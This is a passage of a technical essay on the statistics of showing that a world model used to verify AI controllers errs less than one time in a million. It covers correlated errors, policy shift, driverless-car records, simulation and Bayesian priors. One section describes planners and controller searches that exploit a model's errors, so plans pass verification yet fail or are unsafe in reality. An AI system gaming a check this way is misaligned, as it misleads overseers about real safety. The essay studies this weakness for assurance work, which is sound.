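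Pensia and colleagues also show that the required number depends on which possibility the assessor initially finds unlikely. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model has an error rate of one in a million, and otherwise believes it never errs. This assessor needs about 2.3 million clean minutes, or 4.4 years, to cut the chance of a wrong verdict to one in ten thousand. A sceptic who thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model never errs needs 9.2 million, or 17.5 years, to reach the same level.

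### Observations that repeat one another

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) accept that independence can be a reasonable assumption for a system that rarely has to act, if both the system and its surroundings return to the same state between demands. A reactor's state, however, carries over from one minute to the next. If the coolant is at 290 degrees now, it will be close to 290 degrees in a minute, so the second reading adds little to the first.

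Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. Suppose each reading has correlation $\rho$ with the one before it, $\rho^2$ with the one before that, and so on. The average of $n$ readings then varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent readings. With $\rho = 0.99$, the reactor's 3.0 million minutes are worth about 15,000 independent ones, and it would take about 1,130 years to collect the equivalent of 3.0 million.

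But this formula is for questions about averages, such as whether the model's temperatures are half a degree too high overall. Model errors are rare events that either happen or do not, so the relevant question is whether they cluster. They can be independent of one another even when successive temperatures are almost the same.

Salako and Zhao give several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system that enters such a region stays there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, or the surroundings can become steadily more demanding. They model this with a Markov chain that Klotz proposed in 1973, whose two parameters are the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure is followed by another.

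The chain gives a mixed result for the cooling model. Suppose the overall error rate is one in a million per minute, but an error is followed by another with probability 0.99. Errors then come in bursts of about 100 minutes, and a burst starts only once in 190 years on average. To show at 95% confidence that the overall rate is no higher than one in a million, the engineers would need about 570 clean years instead of 5.7. However, the chance of any error in a year is only about 0.5%, compared with 41% for independent errors at the same overall rate. After 5.7 clean years, the engineers can still claim that bursts start no more than once per million minutes. That rate determines whether a year passes without an error, so short bursts do little to weaken a claim about error-free years.

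Slow changes in conditions can make a long record much less informative. Suppose the model errs only during severe droughts, when the river that cools the plant runs low, and that one year in ten has such a drought. Then 5.7 years of observation have a 55% chance of including no drought. The record would contain 3.0 million error-free minutes and no information about the condition in which the model fails. Adding more reactors on the same river would not help, because they would miss the same droughts.

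An assessor rarely knows how strongly errors cluster, and Salako and Zhao's method accounts for that uncertainty. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, whereas a clean record is compatible with long bursts that have not started yet. Salako and Zhao first derived conservative bounds of this kind in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), for systems that show no failures in testing.

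### A policy that reaches new situations

Software testers try to draw test inputs from the distribution the program will face in use. For a world model, that distribution depends on the policy, because the policy's actions partly determine which situations arise. The engineers may have collected their data while human operators or an older controller ran the plant, but the new controller they verify against the model will run it differently.

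If the two policies are similar enough, the old record still supports a bound. Suppose that in every situation the new policy takes each action with at most $c$ times the probability that the old one did. The probability of any course of events is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the plant's response probabilities. The plant responds in the same way to both policies, so its probabilities cancel when one compares the two products. Over $H$ steps, this gives

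$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{error}) \le c^H\, P_{\text{old}}(\text{error})$$

If the ratio is 1.1 per step, the multiplier over 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, so an error probability of one in a million per 100-minute run becomes a bound of 1.4%.

A case that reaches this bound is easy to construct. Suppose the pump overheats and loses pressure if it runs at its high setting for all 100 minutes of a run, and the model leaves this out. The old controller chose the high setting in 87% of minutes, independently each time, and the new one chooses it in 95.7%. The pump would then overheat about once in 1.1 million runs, or 210 years, under the old controller, but about once in 81 runs, or less than six days, under the new one.

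Most changes of policy are less harmful than this. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the pump setting, the change makes no difference. Otherwise, the damage depends on how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the old one did. If the plant keeps returning to normal conditions, that ratio may stay small even when the horizon is long, but an engineer has to know how large it can get to use it as a limit. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the ratio is infinite and the record supports no bound.

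The engineers could avoid the problem by collecting the record under the new controller. But they would have to run an unproven controller in the plant for years, and start again whenever they changed it. They could also use those years to count harmful events directly, without a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that one should assume the distribution will shift, since using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. That assumption applies to tests of a world model as much as to tests of the AI system.

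### Planners that search out the errors

A new policy might reach the model's errors by accident. A planner is more likely to reach them, because it compares many plans and chooses the one with the best predicted result. A plan's predicted result can be excellent because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose one plan in a million fails in the world but scores higher in the model than all the others. Someone who tries plans at random will pick such a plan about once in a million tries. A planner that scores 9,000 random plans and chooses the highest-scoring one has a 0.9% chance of choosing one of these. If it scores a million, the chance is 63%. The model's error rate over all plans is the same in each case. As *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) puts it, optimisation "concentrates evaluation on model errors that are rare under the data distribution".

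Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect on three released world models that predict the future in the form of image features. In their Wall task, a simulated agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. On 148 problems, they ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling throughout. The planner had solved 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plans after 30 rounds failed on 64 of them.

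One remedy is to forbid actions more extreme than any in the training data. On Wall, this cut the share of solved problems that the planner lost from 52% to 37%. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because almost all the actions were already in the normal range and only their combination caused the model's errors. The model's predicted cost also barely separated failing from successful plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task.

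Tian and colleagues found that the bad plans on Wall exploit position labels in the training data that disagree with the images. They also improved the planner without retraining the world model. They added a small second network that infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. Success on Wall rose to 76%, a large improvement, but about a quarter of the plans still failed.

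A planner can also fail when its world model predicts perfectly. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove this for planners that measure distance to the goal in the model's internal coordinates, because stretching the coordinates can reverse which of two goals is closer without changing any prediction. In a two-room task with a 100-step horizon, they replaced this distance with a learned estimate of the steps remaining. The same planner's success rate rose from 13% to 73% with one world model but fell from 52% to 49% with another. Tian and colleagues largely avoid this ambiguity by calculating the same cost for the state that the simulator actually reached. On Wall, this true cost rose after round 11 while the predicted cost fell.

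The effect is common but far from universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. Two of those six lost none, one out of 46 problems and the other out of 50. Even keeping all 50 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of loss is at most 5.8%, a bound far above one in a million.

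Other recent results point the same way, with varying strength. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that a fixed world model's rankings were useful among ordinary candidate plans but uninformative among plans produced by a long search. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) concludes that a planner needs information beyond the predicted cost to stop safely once success has peaked. In Chen's *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a planner given 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one decision succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. All the differences came from a single scene, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

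Learned models also tend to err in the direction that a planner exploits, by predicting success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by releasing the object too early, and ran the altered actions in simulation to see which ones failed. A released world model gave success-like scores to 79% of 484 failing sequences and was no better than chance at distinguishing the failing sequences from 1,196 altered sequences that still succeeded. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that should have predicted a failed attempt to lift a milk carton but produced a flawless video of a successful lift. It attributes such errors to training data made up mostly of successes. If so, a tester who checked predictions only against successful runs would find few errors.

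Some evidence favors world models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and found only small differences over three training runs of ten episodes each. The paper says this is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Training inside a flawed model can also help. In *HaWMPO* (2026), a robot policy succeeded in 48.7% of simulated tasks before such training, 56.8% after training with an existing method, and 63.7% after training with a method that accounted for false predictions. These are good reasons to use world models, but thirty episodes and an average success rate cannot show that an error is rarer than one in a million.

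*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the world. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, a model gets at least one pair backwards unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly or rates all policies the same. This is true even among near-optimal policies. The theorem covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, and the reversal may be too small to matter.

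A second theorem limits its size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, later rewards count for less so that the effective planning horizon is $H$ steps, and the model's probabilities for the next state are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in total. A reversal in which both rankings differ by more than $g$ is then impossible if

$$H < \sqrt{g/\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and $g$ at 0.01, the safe horizon is 100 steps. For the reactor with an effective horizon of a year, the exact version of the bound allows a reversal of up to 34% of the range of values. The model could score one controller higher by that much when the other would be better for the plant by the same amount. This is a worst case, and most pairs of policies will differ far less, but a planner does not compare policies at random.

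Verifying controllers against the model does not stop a search from exploiting the model's errors. A developer might generate many controllers and keep the best performer among those that pass verification. All of these are safe in the model, but some may be unsafe in the real world. If ignoring a real hazard improves performance in the model, the search will favour controllers that ignore it.

### Inaccurate models that are still adequate

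The robot models misled their planners by predicting better outcomes than actually occurred. Predicting worse outcomes than actually occur can reduce performance, but it doesn't undermine a safety proof.

Suppose a pump setting warms the coolant by two degrees a minute, and the model allows anything from zero to ten. The model is inaccurate as a forecast, but it is adequate because the proof covers every response the model allows, including the plant's actual one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of conservative model where feasible. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest that the model list the things people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check safety for each.

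Wide ranges make a model easier to test as well as safer. One reading outside its range refutes the prediction, so the engineers can go back to counting errors. Optimism also stops being a problem if the planner judges each plan by the worst outcome the model allows. The actual outcome is then at least as good as the planner assumed, however many plans it compared. This protection requires the ranges to be wide enough everywhere, because a planner may find an unusual pump setting where they are too narrow.

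Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, point out that a long plan often depends on a few critical transitions (steps from one state to the next), and that a model can be completely wrong elsewhere without consequence. They derive bounds for one transition at a time. If an agent performs perfectly on suitable goals, each a chain of up to $n$ steps, the probability it relies on for that transition can be inferred from its behaviour to within $1/(2(n+1))$. To reach one in a million, the chains would need about 500,000 steps. The procedure also compares its result with the true probability, which someone must already know. Testing only the critical transitions means fewer checks, but the error allowed for each is still as small as before.

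*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. One reason it gives is that a model may keep only what it needs to predict reward, while two histories that lead to the same reward may differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a cooling model could predict power output almost perfectly but have no variable for valve wear.

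A model that predicts failure too often can still miss too many failures to support a small bound. On a set of longer robot tasks, the model that Xu and colleagues tested scored nearly every sequence as a failure, including 99.7% of those that succeeded. It still scored 2.5% of the failing sequences as successes, about 9 out of 359, which is 25,000 times the rate of one in a million. Xu and colleagues caution that these scores are not calibrated probabilities.

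How wide a range must be depends on how the readings vary, especially at the extremes. If the differences between predicted and actual temperatures follow a normal distribution, a range of five standard deviations on either side leaves out about 0.6 readings in a million. If the engineers know the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that this range leaves out no more than 4% of readings. To guarantee that it leaves out no more than one in a million, they would need 1,000 standard deviations on either side. With a standard deviation of half a degree, the model would have to allow for temperatures 500 degrees above the predicted value, and the verifier could not prove that any pump setting keeps the fuel below its limit.

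## What simulation and accelerated testing can and cannot add

A plant produces one minute of evidence per minute, but a simulator, a computer program that imitates the plant, can run much faster and on many machines at once. If the reactor's engineers have 100 machines that each simulate a thousand minutes per minute, they can produce 3.0 million simulated minutes in half an hour. A one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence needs a record of that length, which would take almost six years to observe at one plant, so the engineers may want to use simulation instead.

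### Making rare failures common

The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo. The engineers run the simulator $n$ times, draw every random event at its natural frequency, and take the fraction of runs that fail as their estimate. If the simulated failure probability is $p$, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of failures. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event. The zero-failure bound needs fewer runs because it only gives an upper limit on the rate. The 100 machines finish in 17 hours if each run lasts one simulated minute, but they need a thousand years if each run has to cover a whole year.

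Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose the fuel overheats only when the main pump trips and a backup valve sticks in the same run, and each happens independently with probability one in a thousand. The engineers raise both probabilities to one in ten, so that about one run in a hundred fails. Each failed run now counts for much less than one failure. Its weight is the natural probability of the two faults divided by their probability in the altered simulator:

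$$w = \frac{0.001 \times 0.001}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.0001$$

If 103 of 10,000 runs fail, the estimate is $103 \times 0.0001 / 10{,}000$, or 1.03 in a million. The typical error is about 10%, which would otherwise take 100 million runs to achieve. This example could be solved without a simulator by multiplying two probabilities, but the same procedure works when a simulator is needed to find which combinations of faults overheat the fuel.

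The engineers do have to know roughly how failures happen. Suppose a slow leak, with a probability of one in a million per run, also overheats the fuel by itself, and the engineers simulate leaks at their natural frequency. The simulated risk is then two in a million. The estimates are correct on average, but in about 99 out of 100 such tests no leak appears in the 10,000 runs, and the estimate is near one in a million, half the simulated risk, with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining test, a leak usually makes the estimate about 60 times too high.

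Splitting leaves the frequencies unchanged and concentrates computing time on runs that are getting closer to failure. Suppose the coolant must pass six temperature marks before the fuel overheats, and at each stage a run has one chance in ten of reaching the next mark. The engineers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first mark. They save the state of those runs, start ten copies of each with fresh random events, and count how many copies reach the second mark. After six rounds they multiply the six fractions and get roughly one in a million from 6,000 short runs. The typical error is about 23%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 32,000 runs, or somewhat more in practice because the copies share a history. Splitting does not help with failures that occur without passing any of the marks first.

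Extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses, so an analyst can apply it to real or simulated data. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* describes its use for car crashes. The analyst measures the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and treats a time below zero as a crash. Under certain conditions, the most extreme values in large samples follow one family of curves, so the analyst can fit a curve to the closest encounters and calculate the probability of a crash. The paper cautions that real data often violate the conditions and that the fitted parameters contain errors. Small errors can greatly change the calculated probability of a rare crash. If a curve with a shape parameter of 0 gives a probability of one in a million, changing only that parameter to 0.1 makes a crash about 170 times as likely, and changing it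 to −0.1 makes a crash impossible.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring such a rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. Automated cars have since built up a very large record of real driving.

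Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has driven almost that distance. In September, Waymo (2026) released crash figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, covering five American urban areas through the end of June. Its published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, regardless of fault, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human rate of about 21, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

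The record is weaker evidence about deaths alone, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. Its count of three crashes includes any fatal ones. Depending on how many of the three were fatal, the 95% bound on fatal crashes is between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles. Even the lower figure only just matches Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. That benchmark also includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

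Waymo also pools every version of its software and hardware, because smaller groups would give weaker statistics. This is reasonable for measuring the whole programme's effect, but a cautious assessor of the newest version would count only the miles since the last change. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. A version that drove all those miles without a fatal crash would have a 95% upper bound of 6.0 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human death rate. Waymo uses the road record as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) to approve each release.

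The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by American car insurers, confirmed the general direction in a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a warning from the institute's president, David Harkey, that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

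Infobae also reports that some critics think a comparison with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in response, which found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for cars built from 2018 to 2021. The age of the other cars is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the study does not fully settle how much the driving software contributes. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate figures can understate rare cases. His objection is more serious for a claim about model error, because such a claim is about rare cases.

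At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time give a 95% upper bound of about seven in ten million per hour. This supports a claim of one in a million per hour, but the bound is still about seven times the rate at which the 1993 papers found testing infeasible. The record counts crashes, so to use it as evidence about a world model, Waymo would have to compare the model's predictions with what happened on those miles.

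### Dense reinforcement learning and its speed-up

Developers use simulation to test cases that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and placed its driving system in them. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but not about crashes that only an automated car would cause, since a collection of human crashes doesn't include them.

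Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to test the car. In their simulator, the other vehicles normally follow a statistical model of human driving. A neural network controls when one of them may do something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply, and how likely that action is. Importance weights then convert the measured crash rate back to the natural rate.

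Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful, and noise from those moments obscures the few informative ones. *Towards provable probabilistic safety*, to which Feng also contributed, notes that the variance of the training signal grows exponentially as critical events become rarer. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so they call the method dense. They tested a real automated car among virtual traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At the upper figure, a test that ordinarily takes 275 million miles would take 2,750.

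The speed-up is how much sooner the test arrives at the traffic model's crash rate than ordinary driving in the same modelled traffic would. The crash rate in real traffic may be different.

### Three errors, of which acceleration reduces one

*Towards provable probabilistic safety* separates these problems. Let $R(\phi,\pi)$ be the probability of an unsafe scenario when a system that behaves according to $\phi$ operates in an environment that behaves according to $\pi$. The simulator uses approximations, $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\pi$, and $n$ runs give an estimated risk $\hat R_n$. The paper leaves out scenarios that formal verification has already proved safe. For the rest,

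$$R(\phi,\pi) \le \hat R_n + \underbrace{|R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)-\hat R_n|}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{|R(\phi,\hat\pi)-R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{system error}} + \underbrace{|R(\phi,\pi)-R(\phi,\hat\pi)|}_{\text{environment error}}$$

The real risk is below a chosen threshold if the whole right-hand side is (Theorem 1 in the paper). This is because everything on the right except $R(\phi,\pi)$ cancels without the absolute value signs, and taking absolute values cannot make the sum smaller.

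More runs, or better chosen ones, reduce the sampling error by bringing $\hat R_n$ closer to $R(\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$. The system and environment errors do not depend on $n$, so the paper lists importance sampling and splitting as remedies for the sampling error alone.

Suppose the reactor's simulator gives a risk of one in a million per run but leaves out a valve fault that adds ten in a million at the plant. After 100 million plain runs, the engineers estimate the risk at 1.0 in a million, give or take 0.1. After 10 billion, the margin is 0.01. The true risk is 11 in a million, so the extra runs have only made the wrong estimate more precise. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because its weights use the simulator's natural frequencies. If the real pump trips ten times as often as it does in the simulator, the weight in the earlier example is ten times too small, and the error can't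 be detected from the simulated results.

Feng and colleagues' method also reduces part of the system error, because it used a real car. The virtual traffic still followed a model, so the environment error remained. *Towards provable probabilistic safety* warns that, for this reason, evaluation in simulation may underestimate the risk.

When engineers make a claim about a world model, they mostly want to know the environment error, which simulation cannot measure without circular reasoning. If they use the cooling model itself as the simulator, they will never see a model error, because they are comparing the model's predictions with readings that the same model generated. A separate simulator with more detailed physics is better, because it can reveal where the cooling model departs from that physics, and the engineers can correct these errors before they matter. But they then need to know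 how far the detailed simulator departs from the plant. If the plant has a fault that this simulator leaves out, no number of simulated runs will reveal it.

### When the real thing can run faster

Acceleration does escape the limit when testers can speed up the real system. Butler and Finelli worked this out for software. A tester who needs $R$ seconds per input, for a program that receives $K$ inputs an hour on a mission of $t$ hours, must spend on average

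$$D = \frac{RKt}{P}$$

seconds to see the first failure, if $P$ is the small probability of failure per mission. With $P$ at $10^{-9}$, a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test, the results are as follows.

| Inputs in actual use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

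A program that has to act only once a month can therefore be shown to be ultra-reliable in a feasible test. Butler and Finelli add that few real-time systems benefit from acceleration, because the tester cannot choose the input rate, slower systems usually do more work per input, and checking each answer may take longer than producing it. Acceleration also doesn't make the method of repeated repair practical. For program A1 with one input a minute, finding the last bug would take 42 years even if tests ran a thousand times faster than actual use.

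Computers have since become cheap enough that the 1,900 years needed to test at one input a minute are less of an obstacle, because 1,900 machines could do the work in a year. This helps in testing the controller's software, as long as the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one without relying on a model of the plant.

A world model's error rate depends on the plant, which nobody can run a thousand times faster, but engineers can sometimes speed up a part of it. A valve that moves once a month would take 83,000 years to complete a million movements in service, but 116 days on a test bench that moves it every ten seconds. The bench test provides real evidence about the valve without a simulator. But a valve that spends four months in clean water does not corrode as it would over decades in the plant, so the test can miss faults that come with age.

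### Anchoring a simulator with real tests

If engineers have some real test results as well as simulations, they can use the real results to measure the simulator's error and correct for it.

One way is to reweight the simulated scenarios to match their real frequencies. Suppose a driving simulator has rain on 5% of trips, while real records show rain on 10%. If the simulated crash rate is four in a million trips in rain and one in a million in dry weather, the uncorrected average is 1.15 in a million. Doubling the weight of each rainy trip and slightly reducing that of each dry trip raises the average to 1.3 in a million. In general, the weight is the ratio of a scenario's real probability to its simulated one. *Towards provable probabilistic safety* proposes calculating the environment error with density-ratio estimation, which estimates this ratio from samples, for example by training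 a classifier to tell real scenarios from simulated ones. The paper concedes that the gap is hard to quantify because the distributions are irregular and involve many variables.

Reweighting also fails for the simulator's most dangerous errors. If a scenario happens in the world but never in the simulator, the ratio is infinite and there is no simulated run to reweight. If the simulator includes a scenario that happens on one real trip in ten million, the real records will usually contain no examples of it, so we cannot use them to check its simulated frequency.

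Another way is to repeat each real test in the simulator under the same conditions and record where the outcomes differ. Let $f$ be 1 if a real test fails and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the simulator's result for the same conditions. With $n$ paired tests and a much larger number $N$ of runs that are only simulated, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)$$

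The left-hand sum is the simulated failure rate, and the right-hand sum corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It resembles the older method of control variates, which additionally multiplies the simulator's results by a coefficient so that a poor simulator adds less noise. If the real tests are a fair sample of actual use, the estimate is correct on average even when the simulator is bad. This answers the objection of circularity, because the correction comes from real tests.

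Simulation can save a lot of real testing when failures are fairly common. Suppose 1% of real tests fail and the simulator reproduces nine out of ten of these failures without false alarms. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% then takes about 1,000 real tests instead of 9,900. If the failure rate is one in a million, an equally good simulator also reduces the number of real tests about tenfold, but only from 100 million to 10 million.

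With fewer tests, the correction can miss an error in the simulator. The valve fault that the reactor's simulator leaves out adds ten failures per million runs, and there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100,000 real tests. If real and simulated outcomes agree every time, the correction and its estimated variance are both zero, and the combined estimate is simply the simulator's own figure. The zero-failure bound reflects the remaining uncertainty, since it shows that reality and simulation could still differ in up to 30 tests per million.

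Engineers can stage a fault they already suspect, such as a stuck valve, in a test loop and check whether the simulator predicts what follows. They can learn more from ten such tests than from years of normal running, though they would still need real data on how often valves stick. They cannot stage a fault that nobody has seen or thought of, so they can find it only by chance in real tests. Showing at 95% confidence that such faults affect no more than one minute in a million still takes 5.7 years in which the simulator matches the plant, no less than it would without a simulator.

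## How much prior belief can add to a short test record

The 5.7-year figure assumes that the engineers start with no opinion of the cooling model. In practice, they know who built it, which physical laws it uses and how well earlier models of the same kind performed. Bayes' theorem lets them combine this knowledge with a test record, and strong enough knowledge could replace years of observation.

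### A prior for the failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer's belief about a failure rate $\lambda$ with a gamma distribution, which has the density

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{b^a\,\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}$$

The observer chooses $a$ and $b$, and $\Gamma(a)$ is the constant that makes the total probability one. The expected failure rate is $a/b$, so the distribution works roughly like a memory of $a$ failures in $b$ hours of running. If the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, $a$ stays the same and $b$ grows to $b+t_0$. The probability that the system survives a further $t$ hours is

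$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

The ignorance prior used earlier is the limiting case with $a=1$ and $b=0$.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer must believe beforehand to end up with a median time to failure of a million hours after a test of only a thousand hours. One solution is $a=0.11$ and $b=837.2$. Before the test, this observer gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. With $a=0.5$ and $b=332{,}333$, the chance beforehand is 49.9%. The second observer's prior belief is equivalent to 38 years of running, and the test adds six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand-hour test must have believed in it before the test.

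This is slightly too strong. An observer with $a=0.1003$ and $b=1$ starts with a 25% chance of survival for a million hours and also ends at 50%. But this observer gave the system only even odds of passing the test. For any prior and any claim,

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{claim and pass})}{P(\text{pass})} \le \frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

If someone is 90% sure that a system will pass a test, seeing it pass can raise their credence in any claim by at most a ninth of its previous value. People who think a system may be extremely reliable usually expect it to pass a short test, so they learn little when it does.

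### Confidence in a stronger claim

Few experts could defend a particular choice of $a$ and $b$. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask only for a claim that the failure probability is at most $y$, and the expert's doubt $x$ that the claim is true.

They started from the licensing of Sizewell B. The original requirement allowed the software in the primary protection system at most one failure in ten thousand demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the plant's safety case found that one in a thousand would be enough. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of one in ten thousand, so one in a thousand was cautious enough to treat as true.

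Bishop and colleagues test this reasoning by interpreting the expert's statement as pessimistically as possible. If the claim is true, the failure probability is exactly $y$, and if it is false, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

Doubt and failure probability are interchangeable in this formula, so the result can never be smaller than the doubt. An expert who believes the failure probability is one in ten thousand must be 99.91% confident in that belief to justify using one in a thousand.

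To support a one-in-a-million claim for the cooling model, an assessor might claim an error rate of one in ten million per minute. The assessor's doubt about this stronger claim can then be at most about $9\times10^{-7}$, which means being 99.99991% confident in it. With 99% confidence, the assessor would have to use an error rate of about 1%, even if the stronger claim were one in a trillion.

Even a short test greatly improves this result, because a system that fails every time would have failed on the first demand. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The conservative figure is 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. It never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has expressed no belief about smaller values.

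Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the chance of an error is at most one in ten million per minute. After about 4,100 error-free minutes, or just under three days, the assessor could support a claim that the chance of an error in the next minute is at most one in a million. But it would take 88 error-free years to establish that 99% confidence by observation, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities. They think an expert would be more comfortable saying that a simple, carefully checked design might be completely right than estimating how rarely a complicated one fails.

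### Credence that the model is adequate

Strigini and Povyakalo base a method on the first kind of judgement. The assessor states only a credence $\theta$ that the system has no faults, which for a world model means it is adequate. The remaining credence, $1-\theta$, could be spread over error rates in any way. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

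Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior here puts all of the remaining credence on a single error probability, $q$. After $n$ error-free steps, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{error at next step}) = \frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

A very high $q$ does little harm to this figure, because the model would almost certainly have made an error already. A very low $q$ also does little harm, because errors are then rare. The worst value lies in between. Leaving out the second term in the denominator can only make the fraction larger, and $q(1-q)^n$ is greatest at $q=1/(n+1)$, where it is about $1/(en)$, with $e$ the base of natural logarithms. The worst case is therefore close to

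$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,e\,n}$$

With a 99% credence that the cooling model is adequate, about 3,700 error-free minutes (less than three days) support a claim that the chance of an error in the next minute is one in a million. With a 90% credence, it takes about 40,000 minutes (about four weeks). The zero-failure bound requires 5.7 years at 95% confidence.

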